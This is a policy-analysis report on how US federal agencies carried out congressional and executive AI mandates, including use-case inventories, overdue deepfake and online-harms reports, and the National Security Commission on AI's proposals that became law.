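The act had a worse record, as none of its four requirements with deadlines had been met. GAO confirmed two of those findings a year later after questioning officials: OMB had not issued its guidance, and OPM had not created its job category. The other two findings need qualifying. Lawrence and colleagues counted the agency plans as overdue from April 2022, but under the act the agencies' time to respond starts only when OMB issues the memorandum. OMB had not issued it, so the plans were not yet due.

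Whether OPM gave the two committees its plan is also unclear, because the act did not require OPM to publish it. GAO later told OPM to finish the job category, estimates and forecasts but made no recommendation about the plan, so OPM may have delivered it.

The only requirement coded as implemented was the GSA's AI centre, which existed before Congress asked for it. So by late 2022 there was no public evidence that the act had led any agency to produce anything new.

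Agencies did somewhat better with the executive orders, verifiably meeting seven of the 22 requirements whose deadlines had passed. But they did badly on some of the most important ones. The 2019 order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans describing their legal authority over AI and any rules they were considering. Only five of the 41 agencies that Lawrence and colleagues thought were covered had done so by November 2022, 18 months after the deadline. The Department of Energy's plan had "None" in every section. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that gave it some authority over AI, 32 ways it was already collecting information about AI, and four planned regulatory actions. If every agency had answered as fully, Congress could have seen where federal law already applied to AI and where it did not.

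### GAO's audit of 23 agencies

In a similar review, GAO compared the AI requirements with agencies' internal documents and met agency officials, which the Stanford researchers could not do. The review ran from April 2022 to December 2023 and included 23 of the 24 agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990, a financial management law that covers the largest parts of the government. GAO left out the Pentagon, whose AI work it had recently audited. It examined 18 requirements from the AI in Government Act, the same two executive orders and an OMB memorandum on regulating AI. Six applied to agencies with government-wide roles and 12 to individual agencies.

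Ten of the 23 agencies had carried out every requirement that applied to them individually, 12 had carried out some, and one was exempt. This is better than the Stanford search suggested, partly because GAO could see unpublished work, looked only at large agencies, and finished a year later. The government-wide offices did worse. Neither OMB nor OPM had fully implemented the requirements GAO tested, and the White House science office had never told agencies which of them had to write plans for regulating AI, which may explain many of the 36 missing plans.

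GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies and by August 2024 had closed four as implemented. One was for OMB to publish a timetable for its AI policies, which Biden's order had already supplied before the audit came out. Two concerned OPM's work on programmes that move staff between agencies, and the fourth concerned a Department of Transportation review of its powers over AI. None of the four was based on the statute. The two recommendations that were, on OMB's guidance and OPM's workforce duties, were still open because each office had done only part of the required work. All 15 recommendations on use-case inventories were also open. GAO has probably closed more since then, as many agencies had promised to finish by the end of 2024 or in January 2025.

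### The use-case inventory becomes law

A use-case inventory is an agency's public list of the ways it uses AI. The December 2020 executive order introduced the requirement. In autumn 2021, the government's council of chief information officers issued guidance that set a deadline of 22 March 2022.

Eight months after that date, Lawrence and colleagues found no inventory covering 168 of 220 agencies and sub-agencies. Some of those bodies may have had no AI to list, so the researchers looked separately at 49 that an earlier study had found using AI. Of these, 23 (47 per cent) still had nothing published.

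The lists that did exist had obvious gaps. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory omitted the face-matching system that Customs and Border Protection uses on travellers, although Customs and Border Protection had written about it publicly. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration supplied 36 of the Commerce Department's 49 entries. The Energy Department listed 45 uses from three offices, but none from a fourth that had advertised more than 60 AI projects two years earlier.

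In December 2022 Congress wrote the inventory into law with the Advancing American AI Act, part of the FY2023 NDAA. The act, now a note to Title 40 of the U.S. Code, gave OMB 60 days to start requiring inventories from agencies and required it to continue for five years. Agencies must list current and planned uses, share the lists with each other and make them public "to the extent practicable". The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

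When Congress wrote the duty into law, it did not fix the problems that had already appeared. The act does not define a "use case". Its definition of an AI system excludes common products such as word processors, but the inventory section does not use that term. OMB is only "encouraged" to create a single public directory, and the act sets no penalty for an agency that publishes nothing.

The same act also required OMB to find a way, by December 2023, to ensure that AI contracts protect privacy, civil rights and government data. OMB had to brief three committees every quarter until it did so. It issued guidance on AI contracts in September 2024, nine months late.

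GAO's 2023 audit found that most agencies had AI inventories, but that most of the inventories were unreliable. Twenty of the 23 agencies reported a total of about 1,200 uses of AI, of which only about 200 were in operation. Five agencies supplied all the required information for every entry. The other 15 inventories had gaps or errors, and two included entries that the agencies later decided were not AI.

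In the 2025 inventories, due in late January 2026, the total rose 70 per cent from the year before, to about 3,600. Some of that growth must reflect fuller reporting rather than more AI, but the totals don't show how much.

Under OMB's 2025 memorandum, agencies must also mark which uses on their lists are "high-impact". By 3 April 2026, they had to apply minimum safeguards to those uses or stop them. The safeguards include testing before deployment, monitoring for harm, and a way for people to appeal. When FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the deadline, the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required details for 90 deployed uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had withdrawn four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any uses that did not meet the requirements.

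Other agencies avoided the safeguards by reclassifying AI uses as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this with two uses, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These changes may have been correct, but an agency that rates its own uses has an incentive to rate them low. The GSA, which had posted its inventory late, did not sort its uses by risk at all. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither replied to FedScoop nor posted an update. Homeland Security was operating under a partial government shutdown at the time. Its high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers identify people by photographing them.

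### The Small Business Administration's missing inventories

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, did not publish the required AI inventory for any year from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. The agency was using AI in that period. In 2021 it deployed a machine-learning tool to catch fraud in pandemic loans.

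Lawrence and colleagues counted the SBA among the agencies that posted either an inventory or an explanation after the Stanford findings came out in December 2022. The SBA presumably posted an explanation, because GAO dates the SBA's first public inventory to March 2026. The agency's web page for the file is dated 12 March (SBA, 2026), about six weeks after the deadline. The inventory has seven entries, all at an early stage.

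An internal SBA list from 2024 included 21 AI uses. Officials told GAO that by March 2025 the agency had abandoned, paused or never deployed each of them, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. The pause gave the agency time to check its uses against new executive orders and learn its new chief information officer's priorities. Several people held that post in the first months of the second Trump administration.

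More than five years after the inventory was first required, the SBA had not decided who was responsible for producing it. In a May 2026 report, GAO recommended that the agency assign that responsibility and write down policies and procedures for producing the inventory.

### Which explanations fit the delays

Lawrence and colleagues mainly blamed a lack of capacity. They said agencies had too few people who understood AI, too few leaders who cared about it, and orders too vague to follow easily. They noted that under 2 per cent of new machine-learning PhDs went into government in 2020, while 60 per cent went into industry. They acknowledged that other explanations were possible.

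The best evidence for choosing between these explanations comes from 2024, when agencies had another set of deadlines. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, looked for the plans that agencies owed under OMB's new memorandum. Of the 35 largest agencies, 30 (86 per cent) had posted a plan or a statement that they used no AI, compared with 12 per cent for the regulatory plans two years earlier. Nineteen of the 24 agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act met the deadline, and the other five followed within weeks. GAO found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 requirements it selected from Biden's order that were due by March 2024.

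Agencies did not achieve this improvement by hiring. Of the chief AI officers they named to lead the work, 89 per cent already held another senior post, and only one came from outside government. About two-thirds of agencies requested no AI money for fiscal year 2025. The others, excluding the Pentagon, requested an average of $270,000 to support the officer. Since agencies improved anyway, a shortage of experts was probably not the main reason that documents had been missing.

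The contents of the plans show the shortage more clearly. Of the 42 agencies that filed a plan, 25 reported writing internal guidance on generative AI (tools that produce text or images), but only 14 mentioned safeguards for it and nine explained how these worked. Two-thirds named barriers to using AI responsibly, most often money, skills and computing equipment. FedScoop's *Stanford report* quoted one official who told the researchers that even the council of chief AI officers had "too little actual knowledge about AI". The researchers also warned of "compliance theater", in which agencies satisfy the rules on paper but change little else.

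Pressure from the White House fits the timing better. OMB and the agencies had left a statute on the same subject unfulfilled for years, but they responded to a presidential order within months. With one exception, the agencies that published inventories soon after the Stanford findings were those under the Chief Financial Officers Act, over which OMB has more authority. But by 2024, ChatGPT had also made AI a subject that every agency head heard about, and GAO and the Stanford researchers had publicly listed the agencies that were behind. The comparison cannot separate the effect of leadership from the effect of general attention.

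Vague wording helps to explain the failures with the inventories, because the 2020 order did not make clear whether a sub-agency should publish its own inventory or whether an agency without AI had to say so. It cannot explain the largest failures, since the act named OMB and OPM, gave them deadlines and described what they had to produce.

Lawrence and colleagues thought the definition of AI in the FY2019 NDAA was broad enough to make compliance difficult. OMB (2024) reported that one commenter on its draft guidance called the same definition too narrow, and that others wanted it to cover automated decision systems explicitly. OMB kept the definition so that its guidance would match the statute.

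Some of the deadlines were tight. The 2019 order gave OMB 180 days for a memorandum on regulating AI, and OMB took 21 months, all under the president who had signed the order. The 270 days in the AI in Government Act may have been too few to consult dozens of agencies and the public. But a tight deadline explains a delay of weeks or a few months, not one of 30 months. Once Biden had set the date, OMB needed only 150 days to publish a draft, take comments and finish, which is strong evidence that time was not the main obstacle, even allowing for any work it had done beforehand.

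The change of administration in January 2021 probably contributed. Trump signed the act and the trustworthy AI order in his last two months, and every deadline in the act fell to officials who had played no part in either. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that agencies may put less effort into policies left by a departing president. Still, Biden's administration had been in office for 38 months when OMB issued its guidance. A transition disrupted the SBA more clearly, but the agency had missed four years of inventories before the second Trump administration replaced its leaders.

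Who had to receive each document may have mattered more than any of these factors. Under the AI in Government Act, only OPM's early plan had to go to Congress. OMB's memorandum went to the agencies, and the agencies' plans went to OMB and the public. So no committee was expecting a document from OMB in September 2021, and the act did not require OMB to explain why the memorandum was missing. GAO scrutinized the delay in an audit, but more than two years after the deadline.

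Congress has responded to the SBA's case with bills that would require more reporting. The SBA AI Adoption Reporting Act of 2026 would order the agency to carry out GAO's recommendation and set a 45-day deadline for an implementation plan. The SBA Artificial Intelligence Utilization Act of 2026, which has passed the House, would require the agency to send Congress a yearly report on the benefits and risks of its AI. FedScoop reported that the House Small Business Committee had approved that bill unanimously. A yearly requirement would at least let a committee know when to expect a report and follow up if it didn't arrive.

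## What happened to the studies of deepfakes, online harms, jobs and emerging technology

Congress has also ordered studies of how AI is used outside the government, including in propaganda and online abuse, and how it affects jobs and industry. Legislators might want to regulate any of these subjects, so the studies are a good test of uptake. Uptake means that a later law, rule or budget relies on a report by citing it or by enacting or funding its proposals. Congress enacted six of the main mandates for these studies between December 2019 and January 2021.

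### The missing report on foreign deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic photo, video or audio recording forged with AI. The first federal law on deepfakes was part of the FY2020 NDAA, which President Trump signed on 20 December 2019, and it did not restrict them. According to WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019), a law firm's note to clients, it required a report on foreign deepfakes and notice to Congress of any aimed at US elections, and it created a prize for research on detecting deepfakes.

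Section 5709 gave the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, 180 days, until 17 June 2020, to send the report to the two congressional intelligence committees. The text, now in the U.S. Code as *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications*, is unusually specific. The director had to assess what China and Russia could do with deepfakes and describe which parts of their governments supported the work. The report also had to cover how quickly and confidently US agencies could recognise a fake, and whether they needed more legal authority, money or specialist staff. It had to be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, but the director did not have to publish it.

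Web searches turn up no published copy. Rob Miller asked the director's office for one through MuckRock, a website that files public-records requests and posts the replies. An answer was due by 9 January 2023. The office told him that about 575 cases were ahead of his, and later estimated that it would need 120 to 180 days. In September 2025 MuckRock still listed the request as awaiting a response. The posted messages don't show whether the report exists.

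The Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2023) gives a little indirect evidence. This short briefing for members was updated in April 2023, almost three years after the deadline. It suggests that members ask whether the Pentagon, the State Department and the intelligence agencies know enough about foreign deepfake technology. The report required by section 5709 was meant to answer much of that question. The briefing describes other deepfake mandates but cites no report from the intelligence director. The Research Service may not have seen one, because the director owed it only to the intelligence committees. Even so, if Congress's own researchers could not cite the report, most members probably could not use it.

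Section 5709 also required yearly updates after the first report. Congress repealed that requirement in December 2022 through the FY2023 NDAA, but the repeal does not show whether Congress had received any updates. The election notices are still required, but only when the director has credible information about a foreign deepfake and can attribute it to a foreign government, an affiliated body or a foreign individual.

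Some observers doubted from the start that a report would lead to legislation. *Rules on deepfakes take hold in the US*, an early 2020 article from the security company Malwarebytes, quoted Lee Tien, a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. He hoped the report would inform later policy but added, "You can lead a horse to water".

### A law named after one way of making fakes

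Trump signed the *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act*, or IOGAN Act, on 23 December 2020. A generative adversarial network is a pair of AI systems trained against each other. For example, one produces fake images while the other tries to tell them from real ones, and the first improves until the second can no longer tell the difference. The act directed the National Science Foundation to support research on manipulated content. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and guidance, to support work on the measurements and standards that detection tools need.

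The text that the Senate passed also required the two agencies to write a joint report within a year of enactment, which made it due by 23 December 2021. According to LegiScan's summary of the House version, *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act*, the agencies had to assess whether they could do detection research with private companies, including digital media companies, and recommend policies to improve coordination between government and industry. A web search finds the bill and summaries of it, but not the report.

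In 2021 and 2022, developers largely replaced adversarial networks with diffusion, a newer method of generating images. The law also covered "other comparable techniques that may be developed in the future", so the agencies could have included diffusion in their report.

Federal research on detection went ahead separately at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds long-range research for the Pentagon. The agency ran one programme on detecting altered photos and videos and followed it with a second. The first ended in fiscal year 2021, so it was under way well before the IOGAN report was due. The Congressional Research Service noted that the agency requested $18 million for the second in fiscal year 2024, $4 million less than Congress had provided the year before.

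### Homeland Security's yearly reports

Senators Rob Portman and Brian Schatz wanted the Department of Homeland Security to examine deepfakes every year. Their Deepfake Report Act passed the Senate in October 2019 and then went to a House subcommittee. Defense One's *Deepfake Threats Would Get Annual DHS Look Under Proposed Law* (2020) reported that in June 2020 they proposed adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act for FY2021. The proposal became section 9004 of that act.

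The law lacks two useful features of the 2019 bills. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 116-93* describes the Portman and Schatz bill as requiring the department to "publish" its yearly report, but section 9004 requires the department only to submit it to Congress. A House bill from 2019 with nearly the same wording would also have required the department to address whether the government needed new legal authority to deal with the report's findings. Section 9004 omits that requirement, though the department still had to recommend ways to identify suspect content and warn users about it.

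As enacted, *Department of Homeland Security reports on digital content forgery technology* (2021) required a first report by 1 January 2022 and then one a year for five years. Five of those dates had passed by the end of 2026. Repeated web searches find one document that is probably one of these section 9004 reports, but no yearly series.

That document is the 99-page *Impacts of Adversarial Use of Generative AI on Homeland Security*, which the department released on 10 January 2025. *DHS Evaluates Tech Used to Create Digital Content Forgeries* (Edwards, 2025) says the document covers the technology behind digital forgeries and how foreign governments and non-governmental organisations could use it. Both subjects closely match the statute's list, although Edwards does not mention the mandate. The document says that detection tools are not enough and points to staff training and software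 that checks a suspect item against its context. It was three years late if it was the department's first report, or nine days late if it was the fourth, in which case the earlier three are hard to find.

When GAO published a two-page brief on deepfakes in March 2024, its short reference list included a paper by three security agencies but none of the reports that Congress had ordered. This suggests that those reports had not become standard references on the subject, though a list that short can't show that they didn't exist.

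### Whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act drew on any of them

Congress eventually legislated against some deepfakes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including images made with AI. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this removal rule.

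The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cite any of the three deepfake mandates or a report written under them, and its definition does not come from them. Section 9004, one of the mandates, covers any audio, video, image or text that someone fabricates with new technology in order to mislead. The act covers only intimate images of a real person. It covers AI-made images only if a reasonable viewer could not tell them from authentic ones, but their maker need not have intended to mislead anyone.

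The timing also makes a connection less likely. Senators introduced the first version of the bill in June 2024, and the Senate passed it that December, a month before Homeland Security released its report. Only an earlier, unpublished report could have influenced the original draft. If the intelligence director's report exists, it went to committees that did not handle the bill, and it was about foreign governments.

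The bill's sponsors explained it largely through the experiences of teenage girls, including one in Texas, whose classmates had used AI to make fake nude pictures of them. Committee staff may have read a mandated report, but the act's origins can be explained without one.

### The FTC's answer on online harms

The *American COMPETE Act* (2020) ordered studies from the FTC and the Department of Commerce. It was part of the spending law of 27 December 2020 that also contained the AI in Government Act.

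One of its subsections told the FTC to study how AI could help identify and remove seven kinds of harmful content, including scams, deepfakes, terrorist propaganda, counterfeit goods and foreign or domestic election disinformation spread through fake accounts. The FTC had a year to finish the study and another six months to report, so its report was due by 27 June 2022 at the latest. The FTC also had to recommend laws that could "advance the adoption and use" of AI for this purpose, wording that assumed that encouraging these tools was a good idea.

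The FTC voted to send its report, *Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation*, on 16 June 2022, 11 days before that deadline. The commission did not share the assumption and urged "great caution", according to IAPP's *FTC report cautions against using AI to combat online harms* (2022), because automated tools could be inaccurate, biased or discriminatory and could encourage companies to collect more data about their users. It advised legislators to make sure the tools did not cause further harm. Holland & Knight's *FTC* (2022), another law firm's note, summarised the evidence as showing that AI had not significantly reduced online harms overall. It also reported the FTC's concern that outsiders knew too little about the algorithms and data that large platforms used. Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that "nobody should treat AI as the solution" to harmful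 content, as Hendrix reported in *FTC Issues Report On Using AI to Address Online Harms* (2022).

The vote was 4–1. Noah Phillips, who dissented, complained that the staff had not consulted outside experts as Congress had asked, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Commissioner Says Agency Report on AI for Online Harms* (2022). The subsection contains no such instruction, so he may have meant a request Congress made elsewhere. In *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan Regarding Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation* (2022), by contrast, Khan thanked the staff for "extensive interviews with stakeholders". She also pointed out that several of the harms Congress had asked about were outside the FTC's jurisdiction.

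Part of the warning is probably out of date. The FTC wrote it five months before ChatGPT's release, about tools that were much worse at understanding context than current models, so its evidence on accuracy cannot be applied to the tools of 2026. But more accurate tools would still raise the concern about surveillance, and a platform could still use them without telling anyone how they work.

No later law is known to rely on the report, but it could have influenced legislation in a way that is hard to detect. Its main advice was to be careful about requiring platforms to use AI, and legislators who took that advice would have left such a requirement out of their bills. The TAKE IT DOWN Act fits the advice, since it relies on people to report images and does not order platforms to scan for them with AI. Its drafters could have had many other reasons for that choice, including concern about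 free speech and the cost to small websites.

### Eight technologies in one Commerce report

The rest of the American COMPETE Act ordered studies of eight technologies. Besides AI, they included quantum computing, blockchain, 3D printing, delivery robots and drones, and advanced materials. Like most of the others, the AI study had the same schedule as the FTC's study, so its report was also due by 27 June 2022.

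For AI, Congress asked for a survey of the industry and of weaknesses in its supply chain. It also asked for a list of the federal agencies with jurisdiction over businesses that use AI, and of every rule, standard and guideline those agencies had issued. This was a second attempt to learn who regulated AI. The 2019 executive order had asked agencies for regulatory plans, but most did not publish them.

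The Secretary of Commerce gave the whole job to NIST, which started collecting evidence late. According to *NIST Seeks Public Comment on Eight Emerging Technology Areas*, by the law firm Akin Gump (2021), NIST published its request for public comments on 22 November 2021, five weeks before the studies were due. Comments were due in January, so NIST had in effect missed the deadline for the studies before it had heard from the public.

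NIST announced the finished report on 17 August 2023, nearly 14 months after the AI portion was due. The report, *American Competitiveness Of a More Productive Emerging Tech Economy Act* (Kimball, Hoehler and colleagues, 2023), has a chapter on each technology area. It draws on published literature, information from agencies, expert interviews and the public comments. NIST wrote it with help from a contracted research institute. The statute made the FTC jointly responsible for the AI study, but NIST says the FTC reviewed the sections on consumer protection and competition.

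One law set the same final deadline for both reports and made both subject to available funds. The FTC used its own staff to answer one question and finished on time. NIST finished late, partly because it had to cover eight technologies, several with their own required surveys and lists. The act let the agencies combine studies after notifying two committees, and NIST put all eight into one document. That may have saved work, but it probably also meant that the AI chapter could not go to Congress until the chapters on drones and new materials were ready.

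The themes common to all the technologies were very general: support for research facilities, partnerships with industry, standards and a skilled workforce. On AI, Executive Gov (2023) reported a more specific suggestion from the literature, that Congress strengthen laws protecting personal data.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which had asked for the report, did notice it. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, by then the committee's chair, recalled in *Chair Rodgers Statement on Commerce Department's Completion of Emerging Tech Reports* (Rodgers, 2023) that its Republicans had written the original proposals more than three years earlier. She also argued that the United States would beat China through innovation and entrepreneurship, since it would never outspend China.

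Rodgers had already co-sponsored a general data privacy bill, which the committee approved by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022. If NIST had met its deadline, the report would have arrived about three weeks before that vote, and members could have cited it. Instead, it came more than a year after the vote and recommended something most of the committee had already voted for. Rodgers helped write another privacy bill in 2024. Neither bill became law, and a report was unlikely to resolve the disputes that stopped them, such as whether a federal law should override stronger state laws.

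### The jobs study and the arrival of ChatGPT

Section 5105 of the FY2021 NDAA, part of the National AI Initiative Act, required a study of how AI would affect American workers. The work went to the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private non-profit bodies that advise the government. Congress appears to have allowed two years, which would have made the report due on 1 January 2023. The National Academy of Sciences dates the report's release to 21 November 2024, nearly 23 months later.

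The delay changed what the report could cover. When Congress ordered the study in January 2021, the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-3, which wrote fluent text but had few users outside the software industry. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month before the report was due. By November 2024, hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, and the best models could write working software, pass professional exams and reason through difficult mathematics problems. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on a computer with little supervision, were beginning to reach the market.

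The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), which updates a 2017 study of information technology and work, discusses generative AI at length. It reviews existing research and covers only what AI can do, how widely people adopt it, and how it affects productivity and the workforce. The review can only be as current as that research. Economists often need a year or more to run and publish a study of a new tool in a workplace, so much of the evidence available in 2024 concerned models older than the ones then on sale.

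Social Science Space's *NAS Report Examines Nexus of AI and Workplace* (2024) quoted the committee's central finding, that it is "impossible" to predict exactly how AI will change and how it will affect the economy and society. But the committee argued that governments, employers, researchers and workers can influence the outcome by designing AI to support human labour and expertise. Work Shift's *Ensuring That AI Helps Workers* noted that the committee admitted people had taken up language models faster than expected.

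A precise forecast would probably have been wrong, though the lack of one can make nearly four years of work look unproductive. The more useful conclusion, as Work Shift described it, was that the country should build its capacity to detect changes quickly and respond to them. That would mean collecting data on jobs and AI use continuously, which a one-off study cannot do and Congress would have to fund separately. No known law has taken up the recommendation.

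### What became of the six studies

| Study | Due | Delivered | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence report on foreign deepfakes | 17 June 2020 | Not found | None |
| IOGAN report on research with industry | 23 December 2021 | Not found | None |
| Homeland Security reports on digital forgeries | Yearly from 1 January 2022 | One likely report, January 2025 | None |
| FTC report on AI and online harms | 27 June 2022 | 16 June 2022, on time | None in law |
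| Commerce report on emerging technology | 27 June 2022 for AI | August 2023, nearly 14 months late | Statement by its sponsor; none in law |
| National Academies study of jobs | Apparently 1 January 2023 | 21 November 2024, nearly 23 months late | None in law |

None of the six is known to have led to a law, rule or budget. This finding is provisional because a member of Congress can use a report in a hearing or while drafting a bill without naming it. With no known success among them, these cases alone cannot explain why some reports succeed, but they can rule out a few simple explanations.

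The FTC's report arrived on time but has no better record of uptake than the two late ones. Publication was not enough either. The American COMPETE Act's two reports are easy to find because the act ordered agencies to post them online, while the two NDAA mandates on deepfakes had no such requirement. Anyone could read the FTC, Commerce and National Academies reports, but their main advice was to be cautious, strengthen privacy law and improve the country's ability to track changes in work. A committee that agreed with all of it would still have had to work out what to put in a bill.

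Legislators did reuse one part of these mandates, the definition of a "digital content forgery". The *Deepfake Task Force Act*, a bill senators introduced in July 2021, defines the term in almost the same words as section 9004. Homeland Security's first report was not due for another five months, so the drafters must have taken the definition from section 9004 or from the 2019 bills it was based on. They could copy it without waiting for the report because it was already in statutory language.

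## Commissions and task forces whose proposals reached the statute book

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) sent Congress draft bill text along with its advice so that lawmakers would have wording ready to copy, like the wording the deepfake task force bill's drafters had found in an existing law. By the commission's own count, 19 of its proposals became law in a single act.

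### Fifteen commissioners and a moving deadline

Congress created the commission in section 1051 of the FY2019 NDAA. Its main backers were Democrat Jim Langevin and Republican Elise Stefanik, both members of the House Armed Services Committee, according to Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security Clear Key Committee*. The statute required the commission to consider how to "advance the development" of AI for national security and defence. The topics included research investment, training, international competition, ethics and the risks of military use. Congress therefore asked mainly how the country could get more and better AI, and treated the dangers as one part of that question.

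Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, the Pentagon chose two and the Department of Commerce chose one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (Simonite, 2021), published in Wired, reported that the charter estimated a budget of $5 million a year and a staff of 26.

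The commission's original timetable was tight. C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future of artificial intelligence?* (2019) described a first report due by February 2019, annual reports due in August 2019 and August 2020, and an end date of October 2020. The commission started work only in the spring of 2019, after its first deadline, and delivered its initial report in July. It later got an extra year and closed on 1 October 2021.

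The National Security Commission on AI published interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, and between them issued two quarterly memos and a series of papers on the pandemic. The commissioners unanimously approved the final report and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The 756-page report set out its main proposals in sixteen chapters. A second part gave agencies detailed steps for carrying them out, with draft bills for Congress and draft executive orders for the president.

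The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, had to sue the commission to see how it reached its advice. EPIC sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires most federal advisory bodies to meet in public and share their papers. EPIC won, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics After Defense Commission Releases Final AI Report* (2021) noted. By the time NSCAI published its *Final Report*, it had held about 15 hours of public meetings, released more than 2,500 pages of records and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. The report's preface presents this openness as one of the commission's guiding principles and doesn't mention the lawsuit.

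The commission's reports are still easy to find, unlike several of the studies Congress ordered on deepfakes. When the commission closed, Executive Gov reported that the government would keep the reports in an archive at the University of North Texas.

### How many proposals became law

The FY2020 NDAA became law too early to include much of the commission's work. President Trump signed it in December 2019, a month after the commission's interim report, which offered 27 "preliminary judgments". The commission made its first concrete proposals in March 2020.

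The commission had its main success with the FY2021 NDAA. The commission counted 19 of its proposals enacted in that law, though it also gave the figure as "over 19". An independent count is hard to find, as is a total that includes later years.

The commission was generous about what it counted as enacted. Its former spokesperson, Tara Rigler, told The Batch (*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*, 2021) that the 19 included funding for AI research outside defence. But an NDAA only authorises spending, and Congress provides the money in separate appropriations acts. The 19 also included a change to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office. In March 2020 the commission wanted the center's director to report to the Secretary of Defense. By September it would accept the director reporting to the deputy secretary if the secretary delegated the job, and Congress made the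 deputy secretary the person the director reports to.

| Subject | What the commission proposed | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Joint AI Center | Director reports to the Secretary of Defense | Director reports to the deputy secretary |
| Steering committee on new technology | Pentagon and intelligence leaders set one up together | Allowed the Pentagon to set one up, then added intelligence officials a year later |
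| National AI Research Resource | A task force and a pilot | Created the task force |
| Non-defence AI research | $2 billion for fiscal 2021 | Authorised research funding in the NDAA |
| Digital Service Academy | A new federal academy for technical civil servants | Not enacted |

It's also hard to turn the 19 into a success rate. Four commissioners told a House subcommittee in 2020 that they had made more than 80 recommendations so far (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, *Joint Written Testimony*). Nineteen would be less than a quarter of those, but many of the 80 were for agencies to carry out and needed no law. The commission also claimed some results from agencies. Rigler said the State Department had formed a cyberspace bureau in January 2021 in response to the commission's concerns.

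A match between a proposal and a statute also does not prove that the commission was responsible. Schmidt and colleagues endorsed the semiconductor provisions of the CHIPS for America Act after legislators had introduced the bill and both chambers had added the provisions to their versions of the NDAA. The national commission's support may have helped, but the provisions already had sponsors in Congress.

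The record after the final report is thinner. In 2021 Langevin and Stefanik got nearly a dozen amendments based on its proposals into the House committee's draft of the next NDAA, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA*. After the act passed, Lamberth (2021), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, wrote that "several" had become law and that she would have liked more. She was a fairly friendly source, since the commission's vice chair was a senior fellow at the same think tank.

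The FY2023 NDAA refers to the commission mainly as a source for officials to consult. Section 7224 required OMB to consider the commission's work when writing its guidance under the AI in Government Act, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary AI Provisions National Defense Authorization Act 2023*. That guidance was already 15 months late. OMB could comply by reading the commission's final report without adopting any of its proposals.

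A better count may exist inside the government. ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247* reproduces a requirement that the Secretary of Defense report every year for two years on each of the commission's proposals for the department. For each one, the secretary had to say whether he would carry it out and either give a timetable or explain why not. He also had to brief the defence committees on the money involved. Few studies ordered by Congress receive a reason for every rejected proposal, though the section does not require the Pentagon to publish its reports.

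### A steering committee, from memo to statute

NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) proposed a Steering Committee on Emerging Technology, an idea that changed a great deal before it became law. The commission thought that existing offices were slow to act on new technologies and that only pressure from the top would change this. It therefore wanted the committee to be chaired jointly by the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, the country's second-ranking military officer, and the principal deputy to the Director of National Intelligence. They would assess new threats, direct defence investment and push the armed forces to adopt new technology.

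The House put a steering committee in section 241 of its FY2021 bill but left out the intelligence agencies. Schmidt and colleagues objected in their September testimony that bringing defence and intelligence together was a central goal of the proposal, because the people who analyse foreign technology should share a plan with the people who build American weapons.

Section 236 of the final act allowed but did not require the Secretary of Defense to establish the committee (the verb is "may"), and it still did not give the intelligence director an equal role. *DOD*, an unsigned summary of the section, gives an expiry date of 1 October 2024.

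A year later Congress changed the committee's membership through section 216 of the FY2022 NDAA, *Improvements Relating to Steering Committee on Emerging Technology and National Security Threats* (ETO AGORA). The amendment added the principal deputy director of national intelligence and provided that the secretary and the intelligence director "may jointly" establish the committee, which left it optional.

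The proposal succeeded by the usual test, since Congress enacted it and then amended the law to match the commission's design more closely. But two officials could have ignored both statutes without breaking either. Enactment is only the first step, and a committee that never meets adds as much to a count of enacted proposals as one that redirects the defence budget.

### The proposals that cost money

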